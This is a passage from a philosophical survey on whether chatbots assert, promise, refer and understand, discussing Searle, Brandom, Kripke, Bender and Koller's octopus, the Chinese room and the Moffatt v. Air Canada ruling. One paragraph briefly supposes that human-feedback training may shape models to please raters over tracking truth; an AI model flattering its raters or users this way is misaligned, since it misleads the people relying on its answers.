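The chatbot's "I promise to hold them until Friday" fits this analysis badly. To hold the keys, the chatbot would need some way to affect what happens to them, such as access to the company's booking system. Without that, it can't do what it promised. It is also unclear who "I" refers to. If the visitor returns on Thursday, the software may open a new conversation with no record of the old one, but a promise needs somebody who is still bound by it then, as the company or the human receptionist could be.

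For Searle, the speaker's intentions turn sounds into a speech act. If the chatbot has no intentions, it has produced the form of a promise, and there is a real promise only if the company made one through the chatbot. Brandom starts with what others are entitled to hold a speaker to. The visitor has good reason to expect the keys on Friday, because the company put the chatbot there to answer such questions. On both accounts his complaint should go to the company, but on Brandom's he does not have to find out what anyone there intended.

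### Do chatbots assert anything?

Asserting is less demanding than promising, since it need not bind the speaker to any future act. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out the case that chatbots make assertions. Some chatbots have the function of giving true information, because their makers trained them for it and people use them for it. Chatbots also seem to switch between claims, questions, warnings and fiction. People who complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" assume that it presents some things as facts, and they do not complain when a story they asked for is untrue. Chatbots can also defend and explain a claim, and retract it when someone shows that it is wrong.

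The argument against holding a model to what it says is that asserting something seems to require beliefs, intentions and some grasp of what the audience thinks, as well as an understanding of the words. Ants that happened to trace a true sentence in the sand, for example, would not have asserted it.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, base their case on norms instead. They think an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement. Models further trained to be correct may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that no one can sanction them. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, a sanction requires that people track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do track how reliable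 chatbots are, and training on human feedback may make a model sensitive to their assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think anything is bad for a current chatbot. They suggest that it would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

They defend this condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track the thermometer's credibility and it responds to their reports, but it doesn't assert anything.

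The example is convincing that a thermometer asserts nothing, but it does not show why. Williams and Bayne point out that a thermometer also cannot explain or defend a reading, switch from reporting to joking, or form anything like a belief. They think that if engineers added these abilities, it would be less obvious that the device asserts nothing. Brandom's account raises a further doubt, because a sanction in his game can be just a loss of standing. People impose that sanction on a chatbot when they stop taking its word, whether or not it cares. Butlin and Viebahn can fairly answer that people do the same to a broken thermometer. Their condition does express something readers care about. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, describes wanting people who assert something in public to stake some reputation on it.

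Several philosophers look for a position in between. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe, in which users treat it as a speaker. On this view, people can still learn from the game, as they do from scientific instruments. Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot only a better prop than a calculator, when it also seems closer to actually being a speaker.

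Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that machines speak for others. He compares them to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request, though she says the words. This suits a company's website better than a general-purpose chatbot, because it is often unclear whom the chatbot would be speaking for. Butlin and Viebahn add that some human proxies only read out a script, while others are free to interpret the wishes of the person they speak for. Proxies of the second kind make their own assertions about what that person thinks, and so need the abilities that the critics say chatbots lack. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves nobody properly responsible for some of what they produce. Responsibility then seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots do not speak at all or people must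 broaden their notion of responsibility.

Williams and Bayne think chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who is asked what she did today may answer "zoo!" She has some features of an asserter, but she may only half understand the word and hardly thinks about her reputation. Chatbots have a different mixture of features. Their behaviour fits the norms of assertion more closely than a toddler's does, and some have belief-like states. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the activity of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Pushing the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

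Calling a chatbot a proto-asserter seems right as a description, since nobody finds a sharp line in a child's development either. It is less useful to the visitor who wants to know whom to blame. When a toddler says "zoo!", people don't hold her to it, and if something depends on it, they ask her parents. The label leaves open who has to answer for a chatbot's claims, though it suggests that for now it will mostly be someone other than the chatbot.

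### A test with Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained that a person who asserts something implies that she believes it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such sentences in *Assertion and Belief* to test whether models grasp what asserting requires of a speaker.

One study tested twelve models on 200 invented statements, each with three endings, as in "The side gate is closed, but that's okay", "… but I don't believe that" and "… but it isn't". The models judged whether each sentence made sense when a woman named Robin said it sincerely. Overall, they accepted the first kind most often and the outright contradiction least, as people do. The researchers then changed the scene so that Robin was reading a sentence aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment. This raised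 acceptance of the "don't believe" version by 40 percentage points, or 53 when the models reasoned before answering, but raised acceptance of the "that's okay" version by only 15 points, or 6 with reasoning. So most models responded to what Robin was doing with the words, as well as to the words themselves.

The other half of the study asked how the models reached these verdicts. A listener who reasons about speakers should think a situation s likely, on hearing an utterance u, to the extent that a speaker in s would say u:

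L(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S(u | s)

Here P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand, and S(u | s) is the probability that a speaker in it would choose u. If S is zero for some situation, L must be zero too. The researchers asked each model what Robin could say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in when she said something. In one situation, Robin has evidence of rain but believes that it is not raining. The models answered that she would say only that it is not raining, yet they included this situation among those in which she might say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."

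Letting the models reason made such mismatches more frequent. Moore's name appeared in the written reasoning of some models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

The inconsistency is real, but it is only indirect evidence about whether chatbots make assertions. Many people who find Moore's sentence absurd could not say why, and might not pass the second half of the test either. The test also concerned what Robin may say, not whether the model itself is bound by the norms of assertion. A model could know all of those norms without being bound by any of them, as a foreigner may know the voting laws of a country where she cannot vote. Butlin and Viebahn's objection would apply even to a model with a perfect score.

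### Who answered for Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for a chatbot's statements. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to another page of the website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full fare, and applied within days. The airline refused, though one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

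In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

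The airline's liability is compatible with the chatbot being a speaker, a proxy or a mere tool. One natural reading is that the airline made the statement and the chatbot only displayed it, but companies are also liable for what their sales staff tell customers, and sales staff still make assertions. Rivers did not need to decide which of the three the chatbot was, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. He had to decide whether the airline took reasonable care that its information was accurate, and a company can fail to do that through a tool as simple as a wrongly set clock.

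The Air Canada case is awkward for anyone who thinks that an assertion always requires a person's intention. Nobody at the airline seems to have decided to offer refunds after travel, and its own policy page ruled them out. If the airline told Moffatt that refunds were available, it did so without anyone there meaning to. Brandom can accept this, because he treats a commitment as a status that others are entitled to attribute. Searle would have to say that the airline was responsible for words that nobody asserted.

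Later rulings have also held companies responsible for what their AI systems say. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a cosmetic medicine company responsible after its chatbot falsely described two of its doctors as specialists. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, though it allowed an appeal. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false statements in its AI-generated search summaries, treating them as Google's own words. In California, a 2025 law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused a harm autonomously.

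Both companies responded as people do to an error on a web page. Air Canada planned to update its chatbot. The German company added an instruction to give neutral answers to questions about specialists, and a filter to block the word. Nobody gave either chatbot a reason to change its mind. For Kripke and Brandom, whether something is a speaker depends partly on how people treat it. The law currently treats chatbots as things that others answer for, which is some evidence that they are not full participants. That evidence would weaken if people began to challenge chatbots directly and the challenges had lasting effects.

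### Asking, repairing and sharing assumptions

Most misunderstandings never reach a court because speakers sort them out as they talk. If the company has two cabinets, a good receptionist asks which one the visitor means. This adds to the common ground, which is roughly what everyone in the conversation believes and can take for granted.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues had language models take turns in recorded dialogues and compared their replies with the people's. The models did less than people to establish common ground, for instance by asking for clarification or confirming they had understood, and tended to presume it instead. Training on people's preferences made this worse. A plausible reason is that raters who judge single replies prefer one that answers immediately over one that asks a question. If so, human feedback, the part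 of training most like correction by a community, discourages something competent speakers do.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh and others, 2025) examined logs of people talking with chatbots. The chatbots were three times less likely than the people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Part of that gap reflects their roles, since the person usually knows what is wanted and the chatbot does not. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models a task either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the task came in pieces. Models often guessed too early what the user wanted and then failed to recover.

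These results come from models of 2023 to 2025, and developers can train a model to ask more questions, so the figures may not apply to the best chatbots of late 2026. But they show that a model can write fluent, grammatical replies while doing little of the joint work of conversation.

Bunzeck, Zarrieß and colleagues (*No usage-based linguistics without language use*, 2026) think that this kind of work is essential to language. Usage-based linguists hold that people learn a language from patterns in its use, and Futrell and Mahowald had presented language models as a success for this tradition. Bunzeck and colleagues, who belong to it, reply that frequencies are only part of the theory. Children learn what words mean by working out what people intend and by attending to things together with them. They cite a study of verb endings in Finnish and Polish. Children mostly hear verbs with "you",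 because adults are talking to them, but they master the "I" forms earlier, presumably because they want to talk about themselves. A computational model that learned from the same kind of input learned the more frequent "you" forms first.

They conclude that using language is a way of acting in the social world, and that language models cannot act in this way. They acknowledge that some researchers now train small models to communicate successfully, but report that in most of these experiments the models got worse at standard language tests and at generating text.

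Futrell and Mahowald accept much of this. They agree that a full explanation of language must include communication, and that something is wrong with learning only from which words occur together. But they reject the assumption that models must always lack what current models lack, which they call "As Good As It Gets." They expect progress from human feedback, from interaction between models, and from tasks that connect language with the world. They suggest that an AI agent helping someone write working code may be in a setting that requires it to have goals.

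They are right that the commentary gives no argument that interaction is impossible for a language model. The verb study involved one particular model, and poor results from small experiments are a reason to try other methods. But their optimism about human feedback looks less secure given what Shaikh and colleagues found about clarification. Training a model to communicate successfully also does not necessarily make it answerable to the people it talks to. A coding agent receives a lower score in training when its program fails, much as the thermometer recalibrates when someone presses the button. The agent does far more with what it learns than the thermometer does, but Butlin and Viebahn's objection depends on whether the failure matters to the agent, and more interaction would not settle that by itself.

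## Do a model's words refer to anything?

If a chatbot writes "The keys to the cabinet are at reception", its sentence can be true or false only if its words stand for something. "Keys" has to stand for keys, just as "Napoleon" stands for a French emperor. Philosophers call this relation "reference". Most arguments about whether chatbots assert things start from the assumption that chatbots' words refer, but a well-known objection is that a system trained on text could never learn what its words refer to.

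### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning connects forms with something outside language, and they write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E contains the expressions of a language and I contains communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it.

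In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and message each other by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and he eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself. He does well when A only wants to chat about her day. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no idea what she means. He has never seen a coconut, so he could not pick one out from a row of objects.

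The story combines two claims. One is a prediction that a system trained on form will sooner or later produce an answer that exposes it. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the problem of the bear and the sticks, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" This prediction has aged badly, since the chatbots of 2026 give sensible advice about bears. The other claim would survive even if the octopus never slipped up. However well he wrote about coconuts, he would not know what "coconut" refers to. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

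1. Meaning is a relation between forms and things outside language.
2. The training data contain only forms.
3. Forms alone do not give a learner enough information to work out the relation.
4. So a system trained only on forms cannot learn meaning.

The first premise is a definition, and the second is true of a base model trained only on text. The third needs more support, which Bender and Koller offer by imagining a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing website GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when they run. It would be unfair to expect such a model to execute a program. But they concede that the code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, so a learner that could recognise these tests might learn some of the code's meaning.

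English text has something similar. People write down what they saw, asked for and received, and the word "coconut" appears in recipes, botany textbooks and accident reports. All this may still be too little to fix what the word refers to, but the definition of form is then not enough to support the premise.

Bender and Koller also cite evidence from children, who don't pick up a language from television. In one study, toddlers learned a new word from a person who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what is possible for other learners. About half the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

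### Harnad's dictionary

The octopus is a new version of an older puzzle. In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, since each definition leads only to more Chinese characters. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is whatever connects words to the things they are about. Harnad wanted to know how the meaning of symbols could be intrinsic to a system rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

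Harnad argued that a basic stock of words gets its meaning through perception. A child who has learned to recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen a zebra. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) applies this to ChatGPT. He argues that learning words from other words depends on some words being directly connected to the senses and to movement, and that ChatGPT lacks this connection.

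Harnad's account seems right about how children start learning words, but it leaves open whether every speaker needs her own perceptual connection or can rely on other people's. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* takes the stricter view, arguing that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because people supply whatever grounding there is. But people also depend on one another for most of their vocabulary. Few people who use the word "quark" could point to evidence of one.

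### How little a speaker needs to know

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held different versions of the traditional view that a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. If that were right, it would be hard for a language model's words to refer to anything, because the model would need knowledge that singles out the right thing. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued against this view in the 1970s.

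Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the attack on the traditional view with a student called Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, though it was actually Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". On the traditional view, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel, because the only information he associates with the name fits Gödel, and his text would be true. But his text is plainly false, and it is about Peano.

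In Kripke's alternative, somebody first fixes what a name refers to, for example when parents name a baby, and the name then passes along a chain of speakers. A man who has heard of Richard Feynman can refer to him without being able to explain any of his physics or tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist.

Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of thing. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false. Her word refers to beeches because she defers to people who know the difference. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O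 here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids that people had been using it for. Externalism is the view that reference depends partly on such facts outside a speaker's head.

### Are language models links in the chain?

Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out the same sentence. Only Luke has said something about Peano, because his word has a history leading back to Peano and the ants' tracks do not. Luke's knowledge cannot explain the difference, since he knows next to nothing about Peano.

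Suppose engineers train a model on the sentence Luke read, and the model produces "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Bender and Koller would say that the model has had access only to form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in its input have a history of people using them to refer to things. This history can fix what a word refers to even if the user has no access to that history. Luke, for example, wrongly thinks that the history of his word leads back to the person who proved the theorem.

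They ask whether a model's words refer, and leave aside Bender and Koller's main concern, which was whether the model has learned what those words refer to. They also don't claim to have proved that the words refer. On their account, reference depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the way that connects Luke to Peano, and the main evidence that it does is that it uses language in ordinary ways.

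One could object that members of a speech community must draw certain inferences, such as "This is a tree" from "This is an elm". Mandelkern and Linzen answer that language models are good at connecting words in this way. Another objection is that only a speaker's intention can settle whether "kiwi" in "Kim won't eat the kiwi" means a fruit or a bird. They reply that the surrounding text often settles it, and that the model's vectors can too, since researchers have found that BERT's vectors for different senses of a word form separate clusters.

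They close with the case of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and who learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. This is a persuasive case against the idea that reference requires the senses. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and readers assume that he means what he writes, so the example does not show that something without wants or intentions could refer.

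### Does borrowing a name require an intention?

The main objection to their argument comes from Ostertag (2025), who points out in *Language Models and Externalism* that Kripke never said a causal chain was enough. Kripke also required each person who receives a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, the word reached her through a chain that leads back to the emperor, but she is not using it to refer to him.

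Ostertag adds a second argument, that a word's history cannot by itself explain what the word refers to. According to the theory of explanation he uses, we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause that is present in one case and absent in the other. For instance, John developed paresis and his two friends did not because paresis only follows untreated syphilis, which only John had. Similarly, we can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since only H₂O figures in the history of our word. But that history cannot explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was present wherever H₂O was and so figures in the history too.

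Appealing to ordinary speakers' deference to chemists does not obviously help, because chemists use "water" strictly in some contexts and loosely in others. We would still have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to only the right uses, without appealing to what those speakers think.

The argument about oxygen is good, but it concerns how a community's word first got its reference. Luke and the language model come later, and they may be able to inherit the reference of "water" however it was established. So the objection about intentions matters more for language models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) also raises it, arguing that a speaker can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature. Externalism therefore removes the need for that knowledge, but speakers still need the intention to refer.

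Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require some intention, but think it would have to be slight. Children refer successfully without thinking about reference or speech communities, so the intention can only be something like an implicit tendency to follow the community's use. They say it is an open question whether a language model can have even that. Ostertag agrees that if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require them, nothing in principle prevents their outputs from referring, but he doubts that either condition holds.

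Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to show that reference does not require an intention to use a name as others do. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that language models have no mental states. He then distinguishes learning a name from using it later. When a person learns a name, something must ensure that she will go on using it as others do, and normally that is her intention to do so. After that, she only has to avoid giving it a new use. People usually say "Obama" without forming any intention about how the name refers.

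Koch thinks a model without intentions automatically meets the condition on later use, because it cannot decide to name an aardvark "Napoleon". For the learning stage, he argues that the model's design takes the place of the intention. Kripke required the intention to rule out cases in which someone breaks with the established use, and engineers build language models to use words as they are used in the training text.

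The philosopher Mitchell Green disputes this in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calling Koch's approach needlessly controversial, partly because models process words quite differently from people. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was comparing what people and models do with words, whatever mechanisms they use.

Green prefers to start from J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. An English speaker can say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters would not form words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual reference.

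Koch objects that a phatic act also requires an intention to speak a particular language, so someone whose cough sounds just like "go" has not said "go". This is a fair reading of Austin, but it seems to conflict with Koch's own argument. If a model's design can replace the intention to preserve a name's reference, it can presumably also replace the intention to produce English.

A harder problem for Koch is that engineers design models to continue patterns of words, which is not quite the same as preserving what the words refer to. Continuing a pattern usually preserves reference, because people use a name in similar ways when they are talking about the same person. It may not when two people share a name and the model mixes up facts about them. But people mix up namesakes too, and nobody concludes from this that names in general do not refer. Gareth Evans's account of names might also help.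 He thought that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, so its reference can change by accident, as "Madagascar" shifted from part of the African mainland to the island. Koch thinks his conclusion also holds on a theory like Evans's.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a chatbot is not a link in the chain because it doesn't intend to refer to anything, but allows that its designers' intentions can give its output meaning. Similarly, the "20" on a thermometer refers to a temperature because somebody made the thermometer to show temperatures.

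In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Jessica Pepp thinks the demand for intentions reflects only half of what meaning is. People's words get meaning in two ways, according to Pepp. What she calls subjectivist semantics explains meaning by speakers' beliefs and intentions, and consumerist semantics explains it by the language they are using, whatever they believe or intend. A language model's words get meaning only in the second way, so their meaning differs from ours but isn't an illusion.

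This explains why both sides find their view obvious, but it still needs an account of when something is using English, since the ants are not. Koch's answer or Green's could provide one, and the experiments on grammar make Green's look fairly strong. When a model's choice of "are" depends on an internal record that "keys" is plural, it is no coincidence that its output matches English grammar.

### Libraries and new names

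The words in a printed book refer to things, though the book has no intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are a "cultural technology" like libraries and printing presses. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) names this view bibliotechnism and examines how much it can explain. On this view, a model passes on what people have written, and its words refer only because theirs did.

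Unlike photocopiers, models produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can account for this. They begin with simple models that choose each word using counts of short word sequences. Such a model may join pieces of old sentences into a new one, but each piece still gets its meaning from the people who wrote the originals. They argue that the same explanation can extend to modern language models. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald reach this conclusion without counting models as members of our speech community.

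New names are more of a problem. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to tidy up a company's software. The agent writes a new piece of code, names it "keytrail", and reports that keytrail is slow when many visitors arrive at once. Nobody has used this name for this code before, so no chain leads from the report back to an earlier human use. Yet the report seems to be about that code, and a programmer can check whether it is true.

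A defender of the library comparison might say that the name is short for a description such as "the code I have just written", whose words are all borrowed. This is a sensible start, since Koch also allows that a model could introduce a name by giving a description. But something has to explain why "keytrail" goes with that description and not another, as a person's decision does when she coins a name. The defender could instead say that the name refers only once the programmer takes it up, but then it referred to nothing in the agent's first report.

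*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* argues that meeting this difficulty makes bibliotechnism so complicated that there is little reason to hold it. It is simpler to suppose that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists hold that a system has such attitudes if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so for them a language model's use of new names is evidence that it has them. This conclusion is modest, because interpretationism does not require consciousness and allows very simple creatures to have beliefs. People who think an intention must be more than a useful explanation will not accept the conclusion, but they still have to explain what "keytrail" refers to.

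### Meaning as a place among other words

All these arguments depend on the premise that meaning requires reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject this premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They hold that a word's meaning lies mostly in how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts, a view called conceptual role semantics. "Justice" and "prime number" have meanings, for example, but nobody learns them by looking at an object. If such relations make up meaning, a model could learn them from text.

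Their evidence comes from the vectors inside neural networks. Researchers can measure how similar two words' vectors u and v are by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a well-trained network, the vector for "lion" should be closer to the one for "tiger" than to the one for "teapot". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that Piantadosi and Hill cite studies in which such similarities agreed with people's judgements. Piantadosi and Hill infer that a model's internal geometry approximately mirrors the relations among human concepts.

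Bender and Koller had already argued that similarity is only a weak reflection of meaning. The main problem is that relations among words may fit more than one way of connecting the words to the world, as with the imaginary language that swaps the meanings of "left" and "right". Piantadosi and Hill can answer that ordinary text would reveal that swap. More text rules out more of the alternatives, but not all of them. Before anyone knew chemistry, "water" had the same relations to other words on Twin Earth as on Earth but referred to something different. Someone who thinks meaning can be the same while reference differs can accept this result, but must then also accept that learning the meaning of "water" is not enough to determine whether a sentence containing the word is true.

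Conceptual role semantics also requires more than geometric relations between representations. Millière and Buckner note that it traditionally requires sensitivity to inference. Chatbots have this sensitivity at least in simple cases, unlike Brandom's parrot.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the deeper difficulty that even on inferential theories, meaning requires some contact with the world. Part of the role of "cat" is that people say "This is a cat" when they see one, and act differently because someone has said it. On such a theory, a model trained only on text could learn at most part of a word's role, though for "prime number" the missing part might be very small.

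*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches. It suggests that a model's outputs are grounded if the model has the right patterns of words occurring together and those patterns have the right causes. The proposal relies heavily on the condition about causes, because this condition brings back the causal history that Kripke and Putnam thought important.

### What feedback, images and action add

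On the accounts so far, any reference a model's words have comes from people. Mollo and Millière (2023), however, argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some models' internal states can be about the world in their own right. They draw on theories in which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A function comes from a history of selection. For example, a heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept its owners' ancestors alive.

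Pretraining selects for whatever predicts the next token, so the states of a base model may have only the function of predicting words. Training on human feedback selects for what raters prefer. If they prefer true answers to false ones, it strengthens the internal states that lead to true answers. A state that carries information about which city is the capital of France then persists partly because that information is correct, and so may have acquired the function of tracking a fact about France. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Patrick Butlin drew a similar distinction in 2021, arguing that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models as such.

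Mollo and Millière's argument is ingenious, but raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and they also reward things other than truth. Training may therefore sometimes give a model's internal states the function of pleasing the rater. Mollo and Millière could reply that animals' perceptions are also unreliable and still have the function of tracking the world. That reply works as long as raters' preferences follow the truth often enough to explain which states survive training. Training on computer code avoids some of the difficulty, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It also supplies the kind of evidence that Bender and Koller conceded could teach a model what Java means.

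Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to be about anything, though many people assume a model needs one. An image reaches a network as a list of numbers, just as a sentence does, so adding images gives the model more patterns to learn but doesn't automatically make those patterns represent anything.

Bender and Koller accept, however, that a learner could acquire meaning from text combined with evidence about the world. Their conclusion therefore does not apply to a model such as Gemini 3, whose pretraining included images. Such a model can pick out a coconut in a photograph, which the octopus could not do.

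Contact with the surroundings also matters for words whose reference changes with the occasion. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) remarks that inheriting a history of use explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses, but that this account is incomplete. In the chatbot's reply about the keys, for example, centuries of English usage can explain why "keys" refers to keys, but not why "the keys to the cabinet" refers to one particular bunch in one particular building. That link might run through a file that an employee wrote after putting the keys in a drawer, in which case the chatbot still relies on what the employee saw. If it had a camera in reception, or controlled the lock on the drawer, the link would be more direct, and the chatbot could itself detect that the keys were gone.

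### Words that mean something to nobody who wrote them

On an externalist account, words can have meaning even if whatever produced them doesn't understand them. The clearest case is the Swahili example, in which the speaker doesn't know that she is talking about dogs. If the same holds for language models, the word "coconut" in the octopus's telegrams may refer to coconuts even if Bender and Koller are right that he never learned what it refers to. So a model's failure to understand its output doesn't show that the output is meaningless. A meaningful reply doesn't show that a chatbot understands anything either, and Mollo and Millière do not claim that models know what their words mean.

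The result fits best with the social view, on which a community's practice gives words their meaning. Many defenders of the abstract view could also accept it if they count the model's sentences as sentences of English. It fits worst with Chomsky's version of the cognitive view. He has long doubted that words themselves refer, and holds instead that people use words to refer. If he is right, a model's words can't inherit reference from its training text, and the remaining question is whether the model itself refers to anything. Baggio and Murphy have replied to Mandelkern and Linzen from this internalist position, which looks for meaning inside the speaker. Koch also distinguishes whether the words refer from whether the model does, and defends only the claim that the words refer.

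People who deny that a chatbot's words have meaning still have to explain why reading them is so useful. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* accepts that the outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. A visitor who reads a chatbot's sentence "The keys to the cabinet are at reception" and finds them there has learned where they are, much as one learns the time from a clock. Philosophers on both sides can agree on this but disagree about whether the sentence was true before the visitor read it.

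## Is understanding more than linguistic competence?

Someone who knows no Swahili can read out a Swahili sentence about dogs and say something meaningful without understanding it. Understanding must therefore involve more than saying meaningful words, but people disagree about what else it involves.

"Understanding" often refers to grasping what a sentence means. A visitor who grasps "The keys to the cabinet are at reception" knows how things would have to be for it to be true. This idea is natural on the abstract view, which holds that English pairs sentences with meanings and that a speaker has to know the pairing. "Understanding" may also refer to using language appropriately, for instance by going to reception or asking which cabinet. This fits the social view, on which a community's practice determines which responses are appropriate.

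Others take understanding to be a conscious experience of meaning. On a second reading, "The receptionist opened the cabinet with the keys" can seem to change from a description of how she opened the cabinet to a description of which one she opened, although the letters stay the same. On this account, understanding is in the speaker's mind, which is also where the cognitive view places language. The two views match only partly, though, because Chomsky never required speakers to be conscious of their I-language.

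### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he had not eaten it, though the story does not say so.

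Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. A set of rules in English tells him which characters to send out when other characters come in, and he recognises them only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he sends back answers. With good enough rules, his answers would look exactly like a native speaker's, yet he would understand nothing of the stories. His argument runs as follows:

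1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
2. A person can follow any such rules without understanding the symbols.
3. So following such rules is not enough for understanding.
4. So no computer understands a story merely because it runs the right program.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines. But he holds that anything that understands must have causal powers equal to a brain's, and that a program alone cannot supply them.

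The best-known objection, the systems reply, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. He adds that the reply begs the question, because the only reason to think the system understands is that its answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute.

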